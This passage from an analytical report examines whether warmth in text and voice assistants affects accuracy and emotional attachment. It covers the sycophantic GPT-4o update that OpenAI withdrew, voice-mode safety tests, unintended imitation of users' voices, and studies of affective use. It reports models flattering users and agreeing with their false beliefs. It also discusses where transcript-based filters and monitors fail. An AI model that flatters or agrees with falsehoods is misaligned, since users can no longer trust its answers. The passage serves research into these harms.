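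Prompting a model to be warm involves no training data, so a mismatch in the data cannot explain a change in accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though strict answer matching may have marked some correct paraphrases wrong. The model scored 74.6% when instructed to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. The blanket instruction also cut Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6%, but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it organise its work. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm prompts lowered accuracy, by up to 14 points when users voiced false beliefs, though less consistently than training did.

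The claim that warmth itself makes models less accurate is therefore weaker than the *Nature* paper alone suggests. Making a model warm in every answer can lower its accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model, the data and the test. The finding that warm models agree more with mistaken users has held up better, mainly because nobody has repeated that test on models whose scores had room to change.

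### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released to the public an update to GPT-4o that involved reinforcement learning. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that it can favour agreeable answers.

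Several layers of testing failed to stop the release. The model did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, while the people at risk from a flattering model are ordinary users who like it.

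In its trial with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These measures reflected much the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the harm of rewarding approval. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

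The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let users opt in to try models and comment on them before release.

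OpenAI gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy fell, if it fell at all. They also cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Flattery also differs from warmth, since an assistant can be kind and still tell someone that a plan is bad. The case is evidence that rewarding users' immediate approval can push a model toward agreeing with them, and that user satisfaction does not prove an assistant is honest.

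### What carries over to speech

Both cases concern wording, so they apply almost directly to a cascaded voice system, whose words all come from a text model. A developer who fine-tunes that model to write warm replies takes the same risk to accuracy as the developer of a text chatbot. Giving the synthesiser a warmer voice doesn't carry this risk because the words stay the same, though listeners may still judge the answer differently.

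In a speech-to-speech model, training aimed at the voice can also change the words. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *WavAlign* that when training rewarded a spoken reply as a whole, it mostly adjusted the text part of the model's output, while the signal for the sound was weak and noisy. A reward meant to produce a caring voice could therefore mainly teach the model to say caring things, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to do.

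Chen and colleagues also found a trade-off in VITA-Audio, an open speech model. Giving more weight to imitating example replies and less to the reward raised its expressiveness score from 2.60 to 2.72 but lowered its average score on reasoning and instruction-following from 52.60 to 49.94. Their final method, which adjusts this balance during training, raised both scores, to 2.92 and 55.24. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least for expressiveness, which in this study included empathy, role play and following instructions about style.

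Other speech studies found no loss of accuracy. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, trained Qwen3-Omni to respond to cues such as a child's voice. Its ratings on a test of empathetic dialogue rose from 3.27 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores on three general tests moved by less than half a point. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026) reports that accuracy on an audio-understanding test stayed at about 39.6% after training for expressive speech. These results are reassuring about general ability, but Ibrahim's warm models also did well on general tests and still agreed with false beliefs.

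As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained or prompted a speech model for warmth and then measured its accuracy or its agreement with false beliefs. The available tests of agreement compare existing systems without varying their warmth. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026), two open speech models challenged a user's false statement in about 15% of their replies. *InteractionBench* (2026) reports that three commercial systems rejected a user's false accusations in 15 of 18 cases, while three open models did so in 2 of 17. Warmth training could lower the rejection rate more in the commercial systems, because the open models' rate is already low.

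The larger error gap with sad users may not carry over to a sad tone of voice. In the text study, users stated their sadness in words, whereas a person speaking may only sound sad. Luo and colleagues found that a frustrated voice caused no detectable change in accuracy in seven of their eight models and made the eighth more accurate. But the models rarely reported hearing the frustration, so this result is weak evidence about an assistant that has learned to notice and soothe distress.

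Reinforcement learning may also have different effects from imitation. Ibrahim's training examples had warm replies to every kind of question, while a model rewarded for suitable tone can still answer factual questions plainly. But agreeing with an unhappy user may be an easy way to earn a high score for kindness.

In a small test, Shi and colleagues trained a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with a reward for empathy and a smaller term for overall quality. Its empathy score on mental-health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA accuracy fell by about six points, as did a measure of honesty under pressure, while TruthfulQA did not change and MedQA rose by two points. The quality term included accuracy, but the judging model had no correct answers to check against. The test was a single run with no comparison run on a reward that ignored empathy, so the losses could have come from the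 training itself rather than the empathy reward.

Existing measures would be enough to test this directly on speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,319 audio questions in which a simulated user doubts the model's answer or suggests another. It measures how often the model abandons a right answer and, separately, how often it accepts a valid correction, so a model cannot do well on both just by being stubborn. A developer could run it on a speech model before and after training for warmth. Given the dispute over the text results, it would also help to test a third version trained on the same conversations in a neutral style.

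## What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model behind ChatGPT's new Advanced Voice Mode, which only a limited group of users could try at the time. In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI has since released newer voice models, so the card covers only an early product at its launch.

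Outsiders cannot tell whether training rewarded warmth in GPT-4o's voice, and the same is true of other commercial voices. OpenAI wrote that it aligned the model to human preferences after the initial training, but it did not disclose what the raters heard or how they scored it.

GPT-4o learned to speak by imitating preset voices that were warm by design, even if no reward ever favoured warmth. OpenAI made these voices with actors, and its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) lists the casting team's criteria from 2023, which included "An approachable voice that inspires trust" and a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice with rich tone". More than 400 actors sent in recordings, the casting team shortlisted 14, and the company picked five. The same criteria applied to all five, so there was no deliberately cool voice whose effects on users could be compared with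 theirs.

### What OpenAI saw and what it expected

Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested versions of GPT-4o for ways it could fail or do harm. Anthropomorphism was one of the risks they tested for. In the last phase, 65 of them held live conversations with the voice mode in the iPhone app.

OpenAI reported one observation about attachment from this work and its own internal trials: some people used language that might indicate they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These instances appeared benign to the company, but it wanted to know how such effects would develop over longer periods.

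A remark like this is an affective cue, but it does not by itself amount to emotional reliance. OpenAI did not report how many people made such remarks, how long they had used the model, or whether people said similar things to the text version. A tester might have meant the remark sincerely, made it as a joke on the last day of the job, or wanted to see how the model would react. The observation shows that some people will talk to a voice assistant this way, but not that they do so because of the voice.

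The rest of the card's discussion of attachment is conjecture, which OpenAI signaled with "may" and "might". Language models make factual errors, and some users believe these errors. OpenAI suggested that a human-like, high-fidelity voice may make this misplaced trust worse, and cited two outside works in support.

One of them is *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (2024), in which Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva of the University of Luxembourg tested how synthetic voice cues affect decisions. According to Communications of the ACM, they concluded that these cues directly affect users' choices. This supports the idea that the sound of a voice matters, but a synthetic voice can be clear and lifelike without being warm, and a changed choice is not necessarily a sign of over-trust. The other is a 2011 handbook chapter by Waber, Williams and colleagues on using the social signals in speech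 to study trust. It predates assistants of this kind by more than a decade.

OpenAI also thought that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. In a footnote, OpenAI added that people might form these relationships either because they prefer the AI or because they have no alternative. Those cases need different responses, since someone who has nobody to talk to loses less by talking to an assistant than someone who has withdrawn from friends.

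OpenAI also conjectured that long use of GPT-4o might change how users treat other people, because the model let them interrupt it at any moment. People expect this of a machine but would find it rude in each other. Researchers could test the conjecture by counting how often people interrupt their friends before and after some months with a voice assistant, but the GPT-4o system card contains no such data.

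OpenAI also warned that an assistant that completes tasks and remembers details about the user could create over-reliance and dependence. These abilities work just as well in text, so any dependence they caused would not be an effect of the voice. The company said it planned to study emotional reliance further, and it later did so by analysing how people used the voice mode and running a four-week trial.

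### Tests that scored only the words

Most of the tests in the GPT-4o system card could not have detected a warm voice, because OpenAI scored only the text of the model's answers. To save effort, the company had converted its existing text tests to speech. A synthesiser called Voice Engine read each question aloud, and GPT-4o answered aloud. OpenAI evaluated the sound itself only where a test required it, as in the tests of voice imitation.

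If $a$ is the recording of an answer, $T$ the step that turns it into text and $S$ the scoring rule, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = S(T(a))$$

Two recordings of the same words have the same transcript, so they get the same score however different the voices are. If the assistant refuses a request by saying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," the score is the same whether it sounds like a recorded announcement or a close friend. GPT-4o's voice could therefore have become much more affectionate from one version to the next without changing any of these results.

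The method works well for questions about wording. In one comparison, OpenAI found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe content in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests, and avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of text tests and 82% of audio tests. Training the model to refuse in text had therefore largely carried over to speech, though the comparison did not measure how the refusals sounded.

The test questions had a similar limitation because they used synthetic speech, which OpenAI acknowledged might not represent the intonation, mood, background noise or overlapping talk of real users. Any of these could change the model's behaviour. OpenAI repeated some tests with 27 English voice samples from speakers of many countries, with different accents, and found that the model's safety behaviour did not vary with the speaker. The card reports no test of how GPT-4o's own voice changed when the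 user sounded lonely or upset, which is when a warm reply would matter most for attachment.

The filters that ran while people used the product also relied on transcripts. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing it may be more evocative or harmful than reading it, and enforced the restriction by running a text classifier on a transcript of the user's request. Such a filter can catch a request for erotic talk, but it can't detect when the assistant says an innocent sentence in a seductive tone.

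### The persuasion study

Red teamers got the model to repeat false claims aloud and to make up conspiracy theories. Some worried that people would find these more convincing in speech, especially if the model was told to sound emotive or emphatic. OpenAI also ran a persuasion study in which people heard the model's actual voice, so its tone could affect the results.

OpenAI surveyed over 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had shifted, and asked again a week later.

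| Format | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human effect | GPT-4o's effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human in both formats, and almost none of its effect remained after a week. OpenAI did not explain the units of the one-week figures or give their margins of error. It also did not report how much of the human effect remained, so the fading may be typical of political persuasion.

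Using thresholds it had set in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low persuasion risk and its text slightly above the threshold for medium risk. The text was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI used different methods to study voice and text, so these ratings do not establish that speech persuades less than text.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of the voice, because GPT-4o and the human speakers differed in their arguments as well as their sound. In conversation, they also differed in how well they responded to the other person. The 78% result could therefore reflect a weak argument in an appealing voice or a strong argument in a dull one.

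The study also does not measure over-trust, because party preferences have no right answer. Its results do count against the stronger fear that a fluent, human-sounding voice would by itself give an AI unusual power over listeners, though they come from a single session on politics in 2024.

### How the model came to speak in a user's voice

During testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice in rare cases. The company released a recording of one, in which the assistant begins its answer in a male voice and suddenly switches to imitating the person it is talking to, according to Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature*.

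OpenAI did not explain the cause, but it disclosed enough about the model to suggest one. GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output one piece at a time and predicts each piece from everything that came before. For a stretch of audio made of pieces $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$ that follows a context $c$, the probability of the whole is

$$p(a_1, \ldots, a_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid c, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

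The context $c$ includes the conversation so far. The likely course of events is as follows, with the last three steps being inference:

1. The conversation opens with a system message, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. In GPT-4o's training data, this message contained a sample of the voice to be used, and the example answers were in that voice. The model thus learned to pick up a voice from a short recording and carry on in it.
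2. The user speaks, and this speech enters the same context. The context now holds two voices that the model could continue.
3. The model normally predicts audio in the assistant's voice, because training rewarded that match. If it loses track of whose turn it is, however, the most natural continuation of the latest speech may be more speech from the user.
4. A few pieces of audio in the user's voice come out. They join the context for the next prediction.
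5. Since speakers rarely change voice in the middle of a sentence, the model now finds more of the user's voice likely, and the imitation continues.

A text model can make a similar mistake by writing the user's next message instead of waiting for it, but a speech model can copy the user's voice as well as their phrasing.

TechRadar's *It's not an echo* attributes the model's imitation of the user's voice to noisy input. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* notes that OpenAI gave no reason and that the technology site Ars Technica suspected background noise. Noise could plausibly make it harder for the model to distinguish the user's turn from its own, but this remains a guess without tests that add noise to some conversations and not to others.

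On this account, the imitation was a by-product of how the model generates speech. There is no sign that training rewarded it or that it served to win the user's affection. But it shows that such a model can reproduce a stranger's voice from the conversation alone, without separate cloning software.

### The safeguards and their test results

OpenAI used two safeguards to keep the model to its preset voices. It trained the model on example answers in those voices, which makes other voices less likely. It also built a separate classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice while the model is still speaking. If they do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. A user might still briefly hear the wrong voice, since the classifier needs some audio to detect a mismatch.

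The company described this classifier's performance with two standard measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real deviations that set off an alarm:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{all real deviations}}$$

In the English test, the classifier caught every deviation (recall of 1.0), and about four in a hundred of its alarms were false (precision of 0.96). In other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision was 0.95, though OpenAI warned that the classifier might cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

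OpenAI said the test included clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human samples. It did not publish the number of each kind, or how many ordinary clips it mixed in, and both affect what the scores mean.

The same precision can correspond to very different false-alarm rates, depending on how common deviations are in the test set. When recall is 1.0, the published precision of 0.96 means one false alarm for every 24 correct ones. If half the test clips were deviations, the classifier wrongly flagged about one ordinary clip in 24, which would be intolerable in a product used by millions. If only one clip in a hundred was a deviation, the rate was about one in 2,400.

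A recall of 1.0 is stronger evidence when the test is large. If a test finds no misses among $n$ deviations, a common rule of thumb is that the true miss rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. With 50 deviations, the classifier could still miss up to 6% in use; with 3,000, only about 0.1%. OpenAI also wrote that the system catches all "meaningful" deviations, but did not define the word. Its conclusion that the remaining risk is minimal may well be right, because the imitation was already rare before the classifier checked for it, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

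These safeguards control whose voice the assistant uses but don't restrict how it speaks. The assistant can speak in a preset voice with any degree of tenderness and still match that voice's sample.

### Whether a copied voice could make people more attached

People might grow fonder of an assistant, or trust it more, because it resembles someone. Any effect may depend on whether the assistant copies the user's way of talking, the user's own voice, or the voice of someone the user knows.

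In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues at Apple tested an assistant that copied how chatty each user was. A hidden experimenter controlled the assistant, rated each request from 1 to 5 for chattiness, and chose a prepared answer at the same level. If a terse user asked about the weather, the assistant might reply "74 and clear." It might tell a talkative user about its sources and say not to bother with a sweater.

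Twenty people took part, 17 of them men. Their average rating of the assistant's trustworthiness rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 after it on a seven-point scale. But everyone used a chatty assistant and a terse one before the mirroring one, and gave the second trust rating only at the end. The rise could have come from any of the three, or from spending half an hour with an assistant that understood every request because a person was running it. Comparing the participants with a group that never used the mirroring assistant would have shown whether mirroring contributed to the rise.

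Metcalf and colleagues also tested mirroring only in the assistant's words, not in how it sounded, so their experiment is evidence about warm or chatty wording. Simple classifiers could predict fairly well from the sound of participants' speech who would prefer a chatty reply. An assistant could use the same method to adjust its wording to each person.

Copying a person's manner of speaking is closer to vocal warmth. People in conversation often drift toward each other's pitch, pace and loudness, which researchers call vocal entrainment. The systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* cites research linking entrainment by artificial agents to higher ratings of trustworthiness and rapport. A voice assistant that slows down for a slow speaker would be doing the same thing, without needing to sound like that person in any other way.

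The best test of a familiar person's voice found little effect. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) showed people an animated character that spoke once in the cloned voice of someone they knew and once in a cloned stranger's voice. The character's appearance and words stayed the same. In one study, 17 students heard their lecturer's voice for about 14 seconds. In the other, 65 members of online communities heard a content creator they followed for about 43 seconds.

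Participants first rated the real person from memory, then the character in each voice. If personality carries over with a voice, ratings of the character should move closer to those of the person. Among the students, this happened for likability and agreeableness. In the larger study, only ratings of extraversion moved closer. That study tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, so the extraversion result could easily be luck.

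The familiar voice did not bring trust in the character significantly closer to trust in the content creator either. This differs slightly from testing whether a familiar voice makes people more trusting, because a listener who distrusts the creator would be expected to distrust the character too. Participants' comments partly explain the weak result. Many recognised the voice but, knowing the original, noticed where the copy differed. More people called the stranger's voice natural or pleasant than said the same of the familiar one. In both conditions, the most common complaint was the character's stiff face.

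Kuch and colleagues caution that the clips were short and that a lecturer is not a parent or partner. Their participants also knew they were watching a character. A familiar voice can be powerful when the listener believes the real person is speaking. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a California woman who wired $5,400 to a caller after he played a recording of what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, who was at work. Such fraud works by deceiving the listener about who is speaking, so an assistant that users know to be an assistant does not have the same hold on them.

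A voice that resembles the user's own, as GPT-4o's did when it copied a user, seems to have a more reliable effect, though usually a small one. For *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) recorded 93 people and had each rate about 100 strangers of the same gender from clips of up to five seconds. Listeners found strangers more likable and trustworthy the more their voices resembled the listener's own, as measured by computer. The typical correlation was 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so similarity accounted for only a few percent of the differences between ratings. The effect was stronger among the most similar voices.

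Marketing research has produced similar findings. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026), Kimberly Hyun and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* and ran four experiments with advertisements. Speakers were more persuasive when their timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, was closer to the listener's. Hyun told Nautilus that none of the AI voices in the experiments sounded exactly like the participant, and that an exact copy might seem creepy.

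However, people may not notice an exact copy of their own voice. In *Your robot, my voice* (2025), Kuch, Heisler and colleagues gave a human-looking robot a clone of each participant's voice. Most participants did not immediately recognise it until the researchers told them. Participants liked the robot more with their own voice, or with one designed to match its appearance, than with a voice that suited neither them nor the robot. Ratings of how human the robot seemed did not differ significantly, so anthropomorphism probably does not explain the extra liking.

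In the most direct test of trust, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray recruited 1,118 people for an online game played for money with an automated partner. Each person first read a consent statement over the phone, and software used some of these recordings to clone the speaker's voice. Some participants then received a message from the partner, usually a promise to cooperate, as text, in a standard male voice or in their own cloned voice. Others received no message. Some participants learned that the partner was an AI. Each then decided whether to join the game, knowing that a selfish partner could take the money and leave them with nothing.

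Of those who heard their own voice and knew it came from an AI, 89.5% joined, compared with 75.4% of all participants. They joined significantly more often than those who heard the standard voice, but the difference was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after Schanke and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. The cloned voice did no better than a written message. A copy of one's own voice may add trust, or it may only avoid the distrust that a crude synthetic voice provokes.

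*Digital Lyrebirds*, the later journal version of this research, again reports significantly more trust in a cloned voice and finds no evidence that telling people about the AI weakens the effect. The effect also grew with audio clarity and quality, so it may be larger with today's voices than with clones made from a phone call. But the partner in the 2022 game always kept its promise, so joining was sensible in every condition and the game did not show that any of the extra trust was misplaced.

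These experiments measured liking, persuasion or trust in short sessions, and none tracked whether people missed the voice afterwards or saw less of their friends. They also used a similar or cloned voice from the first word, whereas GPT-4o began its answer in another voice and switched to the imitation partway through. That switch is more likely to startle users than charm them, and the system would then end the conversation, so the incident itself is unlikely to cause attachment.

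A developer could deliberately give each user an assistant that sounds a little like them, using the recordings a voice product already receives. Training might also produce some resemblance without anyone intending it. If users rate replies more highly when the assistant's pace and pitch are close to their own, a reward based on those ratings would gradually move the assistant's speech toward theirs. OpenAI's classifier would stop the assistant from taking on another person's voice, but it might not flag a preset voice that had only adopted the user's rhythm.

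## How ChatGPT users behaved in voice conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the research on emotional reliance that OpenAI had planned. It describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One was a randomised trial. In the other, OpenAI's researchers observed how people already used ChatGPT, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers expected real-time speech to prompt more emotional use than text.

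### Counting affective cues without reading conversations

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers to find affective cues in more conversations than people could read. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The other 20 check for specific behaviour, 12 in the user's messages, six in the assistant's and two in exchanges between them.

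| Classifier | Whose words | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate Language | User | Affection or thanks, such as calling the chatbot a great friend |
| Distress from Unavailability | User | Anxiety or frustration when the chatbot is down or slow |
| Pet Name | Assistant | Names such as "honey" or "sweetie" |
| Demands | Assistant | Neediness or clinginess toward the user |
| Relationship Title | Both | Asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" |

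A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of the broad classifiers linked to it has returned yes. Otherwise, its result is recorded as no. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but the count leaves out fond remarks in conversations that seemed unemotional overall.

The prompt for Pet Name has a model answer yes, no or unsure to the question "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name". The model is instructed to judge only the last message, using the earlier ones as context. In the sample conversation, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend and the assistant replies "Neat!" The right answer is no because the reply contains no pet name, though the user's remark could well trigger Affectionate Language. The general instructions also require the model to ignore any story the user wants help writing, so that romance in a user's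 fiction isn't counted as love for ChatGPT.

To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. The classifiers ran automatically and kept only their labels. The researchers linked these labels only to an internal user identifier, which let them follow people over time and match some of them to survey answers. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the study excluded users who had reported being under 18.

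Under this design, nobody could open a flagged conversation to see whether the user was joking, and the researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. The classifiers also ran on transcripts, so they missed tone of voice, as did most of the tests in the system card.

OpenAI's announcement mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", but Phang and colleagues analysed a little over three million conversations. The larger number probably refers to the classifications they ran, which totalled about 36 million, or roughly 12 per conversation.

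### Voice compared with text

Before the main analysis, the researchers ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 text and voice conversations from October and November 2024. The voice conversations used one of two ChatGPT modes: Standard Voice Mode, a cascaded system from 2023, or Advanced Voice Mode, which used a single speech-to-speech model. Most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. On average, the classifiers fired slightly more often in Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode.

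That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that expressive speech draws people into emotional talk. If a voice that responds to the user's tone were the main cause, Advanced Voice Mode should have prompted more of it. The researchers suggest that the mode was so new that users hadn't yet got used to talking to it. This is plausible, since people rarely confide in someone they have just met. A later comparison of people who had used each mode for the same length of time could test this explanation.

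The comparison isn't a clean test of vocal warmth either. Different models wrote the words in the two modes, and six of the narrow classifiers score only the assistant's words. Listeners also may not have found Advanced Voice Mode the warmer of the two. In TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, one user calls its tone "flat and robotic" and another compares it to a melodramatic stage actor. These 2025 complaints come from people protesting the loss of the older mode, so they may not represent users in general, but they show that a more expressive system can strike some people as less human. The result therefore counts against expressiveness as the main cause of emotional talk, but it doesn't settle whether hearing any pleasant voice encourages it.

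Conversation length may explain part of the much larger gap between voice and text. In their standard form, the narrow classifiers check every message and count the conversation as positive if any message triggers them. A classifier that wrongly fires on 1% of messages would flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones, even if none contained a real cue. The researchers point out that people may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time aloud, which would give voice conversations more messages.

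They also propose a correction. If a conversation has $N$ messages, of which $m$ trigger the classifier, it replaces the yes-or-no result with the chance that a random sample of $K$ messages would include at least one of the $m$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With $K = 10$, one flagged message in a 40-message conversation gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1. Conversations shorter than $K$ keep their yes-or-no score. When the researchers applied this to the trial data, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the general pattern held. They did not publish a corrected comparison of voice and text on the platform.

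### Who chooses to talk

People choose whether to speak or type, and those who want an emotional conversation may be more likely to speak. This could produce a large gap between voice and text even if voice had no effect on anyone. For example, among 1,000 users with equal numbers of conversations, 100 might show affective cues in 20% of their conversations and the other 900 in 1%, whether they speak or type.

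| | Choose voice | Choose text |
|---|---|---|
| Users who seek emotional talk | 60 | 40 |
| Other users | 90 | 810 |
| Conversations with affective cues | 8.6% | 1.9% |

The rate is about 4.5 times as high in voice, which is within the range the researchers observed. In this invented example, however, the voice changed nobody's behaviour.

Phang and colleagues favour this explanation. In a parallel trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations contained more affective cues. If hearing a voice were enough to multiply such cues several times over, the trial should have shown some of that increase. However, the trial may be a poor guide to voluntary use, because someone required to talk to ChatGPT every day for a study may never have the kind of conversation that another person seeks out.

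Selection can also occur within one person's use of ChatGPT. Someone might type at a desk in the morning and talk while lying awake at night, when they are lonelier and more inclined to confide. Comparing each user's voice and text conversations would control for differences between people, but not for these differences in mood and setting.

### The heavy users

For the main analysis, the researchers followed the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day of the study joined the group and stayed in it. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Because both groups used voice, the comparison does not show how voice differs from text.

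Every classifier fired more often for the heavy users. The rate was more than double for some, including Pet Name, Demands and Expression of Desire (the assistant saying that it wants something from the user). These three classifiers overlap with relationship-seeking. They label what the assistant said, so heavy users heard different words as well as more speech. The labels alone don't show whether users asked for pet names or the model offered them.

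The researchers then narrowed the heavy group to about 6,000 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of even these users triggered them in less than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The distribution was much the same for heavy users with and without custom instructions for ChatGPT, so custom instructions don't explain why activation was concentrated in so few people.

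Such a skewed pattern makes averages misleading. If 90 out of 100 users showed affective cues in 1% of their conversations and the other ten showed them in 40%, the average would be about 5%, which describes neither group, and the ten would account for about four-fifths of all the cues. A developer who watched only the average could miss a serious change among those ten. Typical users' ratings would also give a reward model very little information about the people most at risk.

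In mid-November 2024, the researchers also surveyed both groups through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the control group. The two groups gave similar answers to most questions. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking with it more comfortable than talking with people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Control users were slightly more likely to say they relied on it for knowledge and enjoyed casual conversation with it.

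The survey was optional and appeared only as a pop-up on the website. Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who used voice and little else. About 400 people answered it and met the English-language condition. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the classifiers, including those for expressing affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the assistant. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users themselves recognise.

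Emotional reliance can also show up as neglect of other people, perhaps without any emotional talk. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the AI. The experiment did not isolate voice, but its result suggests that counting pet names and confessions can miss social harm from ordinary use.

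### How heavy users changed over time

The platform study lasted about three months. For each heavy user and each classifier, the researchers fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier:

$$y_d = a + b\,d$$

Here $y_d$ is the share on day $d$, $a$ is the starting level and $b$ is the slope. A slope of 0.005 would mean a rise of half a percentage point a day, or about 15 points in a month. The analysis included only people with at least 14 separate days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

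For most heavy users, the share of conversations with affective cues stayed nearly flat or fell, though it grew for a small group. At least over one season, this is evidence against the most alarming version of the concern, that the typical heavy user's conversations become steadily more emotional.

But the method could not show how anyone became a heavy user. People joined the group only after a day of exceptional use, so whatever made them heavy users had already happened, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. If people talk more emotionally during their busiest spells, some decline after joining was also likely. Fitting a straight line to each person's use also hides any rise followed by a fall. For the few whose lines rose, the researchers had too little information to tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a bereavement or a break-up.

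### Distress when a voice or personality changes

Distress when a familiar assistant changes can be another sign of reliance. The survey asked users whether they agreed with "I will feel upset if ChatGPT's voice changes significantly", and asked the same about its personality. Phang and colleagues report that both groups appeared sensitive to such changes, and that heavy users expected slightly more distress. But users were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical change, and people can be upset by a changed voice or a redesigned website without relying on either emotionally.

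Real product changes have since provided better evidence. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two of them in a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update, according to the *Harvard Gazette* article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

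| Forum | Negative posts before the update | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

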